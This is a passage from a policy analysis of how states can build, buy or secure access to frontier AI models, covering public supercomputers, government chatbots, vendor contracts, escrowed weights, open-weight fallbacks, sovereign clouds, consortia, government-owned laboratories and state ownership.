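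But no supercomputing centre gives one team every chip for three months, because climate scientists and physicists also use the machines. Lavrovsky told Ibrahim that Apertus already takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing and that people dispute the allocation. An AI laboratory also needs computing time for experiments. At $2 per GPU-hour, Anthropic's 2025 spending on research computing would have bought about 2 billion GPU-hours. Alps can supply at most 94 million GPU-hours a year, less than a twentieth of that.

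The European Union's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, runs JUPITER and a network of 19 "AI factories". These are mostly existing or upgraded supercomputers with staff who help companies and researchers use them. They suit models of modest size, such as EuroLLM, which covers all the EU's official languages. A consortium trained its 9-billion-parameter version on a Spanish supercomputer. In 2025, the European Commission proposed up to five much larger "gigafactories", with €20 billion in public and private money. Their newer chips would do several times the work of JUPITER's, so a single gigafactory could probably train a model like Grok 4 in a few months. But private companies have kept expanding. xAI already had about 200,000 chips at its first Memphis site in early 2025, and the same group's Colossus 2 is far larger.

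Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI, which cost about £225 million, and a smaller machine in Cambridge. Politics can disrupt a long programme like this one. A new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans in August 2024, including a large supercomputer in Edinburgh, then restored £750 million for Edinburgh ten months later. A vendor with paying customers would have found it much harder to stop and start like this, and a team halfway through training a national model would probably have left during such a pause.

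The United States has the strongest public computing, though it has the least need for a public general-purpose model. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives hundreds of academic projects time on government machines and machines donated by companies. It helps professors who can't afford chips and was not designed for a single very large training run. President Trump's more ambitious Genesis Mission, ordered in November 2025, directs the Energy Department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and data and to train models for science. Solstice, a machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory, would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, about as many as a European gigafactory.

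Every model programme in the table ran on Nvidia chips, and the new Korean project will too. Finland's LUMI supercomputer uses chips from AMD, which is also American and subject to the same export controls. Upstage is working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, which may eventually let Korea run some of its models on domestic hardware.

### Chatbots built inside government

Some governments build their own applications on models developed by others. In June 2024 the US Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for unclassified military networks, and about 80,000 people used it within a few months. The Army built its own chatbot, CamoGPT, which had around 4,000 daily users in early 2025. That April the Army blocked the Air Force's NIPRGPT on its networks because of concerns about data security.

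The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, starting with Google's Gemini. More than a million people used it within about two months, and the Air Force shut down NIPRGPT at the end of 2025. Officials had ordered staff to use the new platform and advertised it heavily, so the usage figures are not a fair comparison of the products. Still, a general chat tool is a standard product that every vendor sells, and the make-or-buy rule predicts that a state will struggle to make one better or more cheaply. The laboratory's spending on NIPRGPT may nevertheless have been worthwhile, because it gave staff a safe place to learn for 18 months while commercial tools lacked approval.

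The British government's own engineers built Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants. One sorts the replies to public consultations, another searches parliamentary debates, and a third takes minutes. These jobs are more specific to government, so there are fewer ready-made products to buy. The consultation tool's first real test was a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures with more than 2,000 responses, where it grouped the answers into much the same themes as officials did. The government expects the tool to save about £20 million a year across all consultations, though that depends on departments trusting the results.

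Humphrey, the British government's set of AI tools, uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ministers said in 2025 that taking notes on an hour-long meeting cost less than 50 pence, a price that no British model could have matched. Humphrey's engineers can change the model behind the tools, as the US Food and Drug Administration did with Elsa, its AI assistant.

Older figures on in-house government AI require caution for the same reason. *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a report by David Freeman Engstrom, Daniel Ho and colleagues for a US federal agency, surveyed 142 federal bodies and examined 157 uses of AI, 53 per cent of which agency staff had built. Most were narrow systems that a few good analysts could train on the agency's own records, such as one that flags suspicious trades.

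The count has since grown to more than 1,700 uses in the 2024 federal inventory, over twice as many as the year before. Among 11 agencies that GAO examined, uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282 in a year. An agency may record a new chatbot as its own work when its staff wrote the interface and a vendor trained the model. A share comparable to the 53 per cent would therefore have to count interfaces and models separately. The share of models built in-house would surely be far lower now than in 2020, because agencies could train their own fraud detectors but can't train a model like Claude.

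### The defence that nobody was aiming for the frontier

When version 1.5 of Apertus came out, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models". The aim was a model that organisations could inspect and build on, so its developers can fairly reject comparisons with ChatGPT. Singapore can fairly make much the same defence, as the Emirates have been able to since 2023. South Korea can't, because it has published its 95 per cent target.

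The strongest case for the weaker models is their usefulness in local languages. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages, and the Korean ministry singled out SK Telecom's model for its Korean and mathematics. Lu and colleagues report that Malaysia's ILMU beats global models on tests in Malay. But Artificialy sells services based on Apertus, and developers naturally publish the tests they win. An advantage in a widely spoken language such as Korean may disappear as commercial models improve. It is more likely to last in Romansh or Lao, because few customers would pay a laboratory to improve its models in those languages.

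Christoph judges public models by the bargaining power they bring. Since anyone can download Apertus, Switzerland can't threaten to withhold it, so he would charge it to the research budget. He is right that Apertus gives Switzerland no leverage over others. It is just as useful as a fallback when anyone can download it, but Switzerland could have downloaded a stronger Chinese model for free. The benefits of building Apertus were knowledge of the training data and a team that knows how to train a model.

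The value of that team is hard to measure. The engineers who trained Apertus tracked down a bug in a graphics driver, a fault in the Linux kernel that crashed machines, and slow storage that made the training speed fluctuate widely. They will be quicker next time, and few people outside the large laboratories have solved such problems with 4,096 chips. If Alibaba and the others stop releasing weights, Switzerland has people who could keep an old model going or train a modest new one, but it will keep that ability only if it continues to pay them to do this work.

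## Arrangements between building and buying

A state that can't justify building its own frontier model can still protect itself against many of the risks of buying one. It can negotiate better contract terms, keep an open-weight model ready as a backup, or use a cloud run by a local firm. It can also share control with a company or with other governments. These arrangements guard against different risks, and some replace one dependence with another.

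### What a contract can secure

The cheapest protection against dependence on one vendor is a common interface that lets an agency send requests to whichever model it chooses. EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026) reports that one SAP product offers more than 70 models this way. The Pentagon came late to the idea. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, Emil Michael recalls "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" when officials saw how much they depended on Claude and that they had no alternative.

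Germany's cloud contracts use a similar design, according to *KI-Cloud und GovTech* (Cornelißen 2026), which reconstructs them from procurement notices. In April 2026 a subsidiary of GovTech Deutschland, an association to which the federal digital ministry belongs, hired the IT company Bechtle as a broker. Public projects can order up to €250 million of services from seven clouds through Bechtle. Three of the clouds are American, so the other four would remain available if the US government cut off access to those three. A separate contract, worth up to €30.78 million, pays Codesphere for software that runs applications across several clouds.

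There are fewer independent suppliers than contracts. The digital ministry split its own €249.6 million AI cloud between T-Systems and SVA. But STACKIT, a German cloud on the broker's list, says it also provides the infrastructure for SVA's part, and T-Systems' parent company, Telekom, is on the list too. GovTech itself has a contract only with the broker, Bechtle, and could become locked in to it. As with the Pentagon's JWCC contract, being able to choose a cloud for new projects doesn't mean a running project can switch freely.

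An exit plan sets out how an agency would change suppliers and how long it would take. The plan is of little use until somebody has tested it. To test it, an agency could send 5 per cent of its requests to a second vendor all year and run one office entirely on that vendor for a week. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks since January 2025 to test their plans for leaving critical technology suppliers, and governments could hold their own ministries to the same standard.

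If such practice costs $4 million a year and cuts an agency's switching cost from $60 million to $15 million, the highest renewal price in the two-period example of lock-in falls from $160 million to $115 million. But vendors that expect to earn less at renewal will also offer a smaller opening discount, so the first price rises from $40 million to $85 million and the total is still $200 million. An agency whose vendors competed hard for the first contract therefore saves nothing on price, while one that is already locked in saves up to $45 million, less the cost of the practice. The better reason to pay for the practice is that it lets either agency leave quickly if its vendor stops supplying it.

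Audit rights let a customer inspect a vendor's logs, test records and security. They help with oversight if the customer has people who know what to look for. Step-in rights let the customer take over a failing service. When the private operator of Britain's East Coast railway could no longer afford its contract in 2018, a state-owned company took over with the same staff and trains. That was possible because the operator leased its trains and didn't own the track. A ministry could do the same with a model on dedicated machines if the contract let it take over the lease on the chips and hire the people who ran them. It could hardly take over a service that also handles requests from millions of other customers.

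### Why weights in escrow are worth little

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral party holds something and releases it only if certain events occur. Software buyers have long used escrow for source code, in case a supplier goes bankrupt. A state could ask a laboratory to deposit a model's weights on the same terms, but if they were released, the state would need much more than the weights to use the model.

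It would need chips, to begin with. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory, so it takes at least six of Nvidia's B200 chips just to load it. Serving a government takes many more. Suppose 20,000 officials are waiting for answers at once, each answer arrives at 50 tokens a second, and a server with eight chips produces 10,000 tokens a second. The state needs

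20,000 × 50 ÷ 10,000 = 100 servers,

or 800 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost $24 million before the building and staff. If the state hasn't bought them beforehand, it will be shopping for them at the same time as every other customer the vendor has left behind.

The state would also need the serving software, which spreads a model over many chips and schedules requests. The vendor may have written this software for different hardware than the state has. Anthropic, for instance, runs Claude on chips from Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia. The state would also need the filters and agent tools that the vendor built around the model, and the deposit may not include them.

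An escrowed copy also has to be recent. In cyber work, open-weight models trail the frontier by six or seven months, so a deposit older than that is no more useful than a model the state could download for free. The laboratory would have to deposit every new version, and each deposit is another copy of its most valuable asset that someone could steal.

Escrow protects foreign buyers least against the risk that worries them most, a US order cutting off their service. If the neutral party holds the weights in the United States, handing them to a Swiss ministry is an export, which the same order could forbid. Depositing the weights in Zurich avoids this problem only if they arrive before the order is issued, and even then US re-export rules may apply. A state that can get a vendor to agree to a deposit abroad would do better to ask for a licensed copy that runs on its own machines every day.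 Escrow could then cover the documentation and any keys needed to keep that copy running.

### Open weights as a fallback

An open-weight model on the state's own machines gives most of this protection without the vendor's consent. No outsider can switch off the copy, and an agency that has one can refuse a vendor's bad renewal offer. The state must pay for the machines and for a team to adapt and test each new release. If the team also uses the model for some routine work, it can find faults before the state has to rely on the model in an emergency.

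Several American start-ups now adapt open models for classified networks and for troops who may lose their connection. Sherman Williams, who invests in such companies, told Defense One that a model "85% as capable" on a damaged network is better than GPT-5 in a data centre that nobody can reach. He has a financial interest in that argument, but it also holds for a ministry whose access has been cut off. The start-ups also offer deployments that some vendors choose not to provide. OpenAI, for example, limits its Pentagon deployment to a cloud API, which it says keeps its models out of weapons.

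The main weakness of this fallback is its uncertain supply of new models. Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models, and in November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees warned against relying on them. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), followed a seven-month investigation that examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

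The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They argue that models will be harder to remove, because people can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from. This is a good reason for a government to record which models it and its contractors use. But a ministry that knows it has a Chinese model behind a common interface can replace it far more cheaply than a phone company can replace its masts, because the ministry mainly has to test the substitute.

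Future access is a concern for a state planning to use Chinese models as a fallback. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

The chairmen also say that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview could five months earlier, so it still lags, but by less. The finding means that states can download a strong tool for testing their own networks, and that attackers can download it too. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing the model's safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars of computing.

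The chairmen concede that the United States has no open-weight rival comparable in price and performance. Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Good American open models would also help foreign governments, because Washington couldn't recall the weights once they were downloaded. Until such models exist, a cautious state can keep copies of models from developers in more than one country and accept that some will be weaker.

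### What "sovereign" clouds guarantee

The large US cloud companies sell "sovereign" clouds to governments that want both local control and American technology. The protection a customer gets depends largely on who owns and runs the machines. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, for instance, has separate infrastructure and staff who live in the EU. But because Amazon owns it, Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it offers less legal protection than a cloud run by a local partner.

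S3NS is such a cloud. It runs on Google's technology, and the French defence group Thales owns most of it. The local operator manages access, which is meant to put the data beyond the reach of US court orders. This arrangement protects less against an export ban. S3NS could keep its machines on for a while, but without software updates it would become less secure every month. Disconnected clouds would probably last longest because they don't need the vendor's network, though they also need updates.

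A state that runs a vendor's model in a protected cloud may not control the model itself. By June 2026 OpenAI had 18 partnerships under its OpenAI for Countries programme, which offers local versions of its products and, in some places, local data centres, but customers can't inspect or modify the underlying models. Song and colleagues warn that such offers can "simulate autonomy while deepening dependency". A country can also lose a "sovereign" project without any government ordering it, as when OpenAI chose to shelve its British data-centre project.

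These clouds cost more to run than ordinary ones, but the extra money may be well spent for records that must stay under local law. Meinhardt and colleagues relied on public announcements, so their review describes what the companies promise but can't show how well a cloud would work in a real cut-off. Their institute at Stanford has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. This funding makes their criticism of those companies' products more credible, but it is also a reason to look harder at their advice that governments accept some dependence on US suppliers.

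European companies offer alternatives that don't run on a US cloud. Numspot, which a French public bank founded with three companies, plans to offer Mistral's models to public bodies as a fully managed service, according to LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026). Customers would be limited to what Mistral can supply.

### Mistral, SAP and two governments

Mistral is the closest thing Europe has to a champion in frontier AI. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the agreement lets the French armed forces and related bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission, use Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry's AI agency oversees the agreement.

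France and Germany had larger plans for their partnership with Mistral and SAP. According to the German digital ministry's November press release, *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (BMDS, 2025), civil servants would get AI for sorting invoices, drafting documents and checking whether people qualify for services. Ministers from both countries would chair a joint board. SAP (2025) planned to supply Mistral's models through its business platform. The four parties promised to sign a binding agreement by mid-2026.

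By December Germany had not signed a framework agreement with Mistral and SAP. In October, Gerke reported in *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* that the country had withdrawn. The Global Times, citing the newspaper Die Welt, reported that a government spokesman had said there were no plans to buy from Mistral and that the companies would continue by themselves. The digital ministry then denied any withdrawal and said the cooperation was continuing unchanged, according to heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026). The Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026) partly explains the confusion. The government told parliament that it had signed only a letter of intent, so it had no contract to withdraw from.

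Lu and colleagues described the announced system as if it already existed, with European hosting and a European board that let the two states reclaim control. Germany had no binding right to any of it, and such an announcement does not protect a government against a cut-off.

The plan would also have moved some of the dependence to SAP. A ministry could have changed models fairly easily, since SAP works with other developers too. Verdict notes that SAP launched "OpenAI for Germany" two months before the Mistral announcement. But SAP would also have supplied the accounting system, which is much harder to replace than a model.

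Mistral needs foreign partners. It raised €3 billion in a round led by South Korea's Samsung, at a valuation above €21 billion, according to Euractiv's *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet*. Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal* reports that Microsoft committed to expanding computing in Europe as part of a wider collaboration. Foreign money and customers help Mistral pay the fixed costs of its models, so a government that wants a strong champion shouldn't discourage them, but it also shouldn't assume that a French company is free of American suppliers.

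A government that will buy only from its champion also recreates the problem of relying on a single approved vendor. Germany at least has another candidate, because the Canadian company Cohere has merged with the German developer Aleph Alpha. German media suggested that this competition was one reason Berlin changed course. Canada's strategy is to build first, partner second and buy abroad last. Jaxson Khan, writing in Policy Options, supports Cohere but would reverse that order for models, since waiting for a domestic product could slow the adoption of AI. His order makes sense for most office work, but speed of adoption should not decide the choice for a system that must keep working if a vendor cuts off access.

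### Sharing the cost among governments

Several governments could also share a model. In the earlier break-even example, a programme that cost an extra $4.5 billion a year was worthwhile if a cut-off would do $45 billion of damage. Ten equal partners would pay $0.45 billion each, and each would need to expect damage of only $4.5 billion. If a partner thinks there is just a 75 per cent chance that the shared model will be available when needed, its threshold rises to

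4.5 ÷ 0.75 = $6 billion.

The EU built a shared satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the US military controls GPS, which is free to use. Private companies were supposed to pay for much of Galileo, but in 2007 they failed to agree on who would bear the risk, so the public paid instead. The first services began in December 2016, about eight years later than planned. In July 2019 Galileo failed for nearly a week, and users' devices fell back on GPS. Britain helped pay for Galileo but lost access to its secure signal after leaving the EU.

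Galileo is still useful despite its delays because a navigation signal keeps its value for decades, but a frontier model that arrived eight years late would be obsolete. An AI consortium would therefore need managers who can spend money and hire without every member's approval, and members would have to give up the usual demand that contracts go to their own companies in proportion to what they pay. Members would also have to agree in advance who may run the weights after a dispute. The simplest solution is to give every member a copy from the first day.

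Governments can cooperate without building a whole model together. Khan proposes a compact among middle powers to pool computing, align safety standards and buy together. Joint purchasing would give Canada and its partners more power to negotiate a vendor's price. The US government could still cut all of them off, though that would cost American companies more than cutting off one country. A shared testing team or fallback would be quicker to set up than a shared laboratory, and members could leave without losing much.

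### The nuclear-weapons laboratories

The United States has long kept ownership of a dangerous technology, nuclear weapons, while paying others to develop it. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which design the weapons, are government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratories. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, while a contractor employs the staff and manages the work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, sets the tasks, keeps an office at each site and grades the contractor every year. It reimburses the contractor's costs and pays a fee that depends partly on the grade.

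This division deals with some of the earlier problems. An operator can't keep the money it saves by skipping a safety test, so it has less reason to cut costs in the harmful way Hart and colleagues feared, though it also has less reason to be thrifty. The staff aren't civil servants, so the operator can pay them more than the federal scale. Los Alamos and Livermore both design warheads and review each other's work, which gives the government a second expert opinion from people who have seen the classified details.

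The government can also change operators without losing the laboratory. Los Alamos packed a drum of waste with the wrong absorbent, an organic cat litter, and in 2014 the drum burst in an underground store, which closed for nearly three years. The NNSA cut the operator's fee by about 90 per cent and later put the contract up for competition. A new operator took over in 2018 and kept most of the staff. The change was only partial, because the University of California has belonged to every team that has run Los Alamos since 1943.

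The US nuclear weapons laboratories have maintained the country's arsenal without a nuclear test since 1992, and in 2022 Livermore achieved the first fusion experiment to release more energy than its lasers delivered to the target. The laser facility had opened years late and far over budget. In 2014, a congressional advisory panel concluded that relations between the government and its laboratories had broken down, with officials checking small tasks instead of judging results. Britain used a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) contract for its own warhead work from 1993, then brought the operator into public ownership in 2021. These cases suggest that a state can obtain first-rate secret research this way, though the work may be expensive and hard to supervise.

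To be able to replace the operator of a frontier model project, the state would have to own everything a new one needed: the weights, code, training data, records of failed experiments and chips. The staff would also have to stay when the operator changed. That would be harder than in nuclear weapons work, because people who can train frontier models could quickly move to private laboratories, while warhead designers have few other employers. The operator would also need to have no rival product, or it might save its best ideas for that product. This rules out the most experienced companies, unless they accept strict separation between the state's project and their own products.

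The budget would be a further difficulty. Los Alamos spends about $5 billion a year, close to the cost of the programme in the break-even example, but frontier laboratories have been multiplying their computing budgets every year. The government also gives up no economies of scale by making its own warheads, because it is the only lawful customer, whereas a general-purpose model could serve users worldwide. The GOCO design therefore suits a model trained on intelligence files or weapons data much better than a public rival to ChatGPT. The United States already combines a GOCO laboratory with a vendor's model at Los Alamos, where a contractor runs OpenAI's model on a government machine.

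### Shares and nationalisation

A government can also buy part of a laboratory. Its control depends more on the terms than on the size of the stake. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, but no seat on the board. Two months earlier, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the US government received, at no cost, a "golden share" that lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. That share gives the government far more of the residual control rights than its Intel stake does.

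A golden share could help a state with a promising laboratory that foreigners might buy. Britain holds special shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems that help keep them under British control. It had none in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. But investors will pay less for a company they can't freely sell, so its founders will find it harder to raise money for chips.

Owning ordinary shares does little to secure a foreign customer's access. State investment funds from Singapore and Qatar had invested in Anthropic before June 2026, but the US order made no exception for shareholders' countries. A 10% stake in Mistral would cost about €2.1 billion at its latest valuation. Buying it would help finance a European alternative, but a licensed copy of the model weights would give a ministry more secure access.

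Bernie Sanders's proposal for public ownership of half of the large AI companies goes much further. The case for it is strongest if AI makes a few companies enormously profitable, because the public would share in the gains. A tax could also give the public a share, without the conflict of interest that comes with ownership. Buying half of a $1 trillion company at market price would cost $500 billion, and owners who were paid less could sue, because the Constitution requires the government to compensate people for property it takes.

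Full nationalisation would give a host government the weights, the code and the power to decide what the model may do, but the government couldn't make the researchers stay. In Grossman and Hart's theory, it would also give the people improving the model less reason to continue, since they would no longer own the results. Foreign customers would be buying directly from the government whose orders they fear, with no company to lobby or sue on their behalf. The United States could get most of what it wants for defence from a licensed copy and a contract that permits all lawful uses, at a tiny fraction of the price.

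The table gives a rough judgement of how each arrangement compares with buying one foreign vendor's model through an API. The last row applies only to a host state.

| Arrangement | Lock-in | Hold-up | Foreign cut-off | Oversight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several vendors and a tested exit | Lower | Lower | Helps only across countries | Better with audit rights | Low |
| Escrowed weights | Little change | Slightly lower | Weak without chips and recent copies | Little change | Low, plus idle chips |
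| Open-weight fallback | Lower | Lower | Existing copy is safe | Better, though training data is often secret | Moderate |
| "Sovereign" cloud | Can rise | Little change | Partial protection | Better for data than for models | Moderate |
| Domestic champion | Can rise | Depends on rivals | Safer model, foreign chips | Better | Moderate to high |
| Consortium | Shifts to the consortium | Possible between members | Safer if every member has a copy | Shared | High, but divided |
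| GOCO laboratory | Lower if the state owns everything | Staff can still leave | Safer model, foreign chips for most | Strong if inspectors are good | Very high |
| Minority stake | No change | Little change | No change if the laboratory is foreign | Conflict of interest | High |
| Nationalisation | Shifts to the state | Staff can still leave | Little risk to begin with | More access, fewer outside checks | Extreme |
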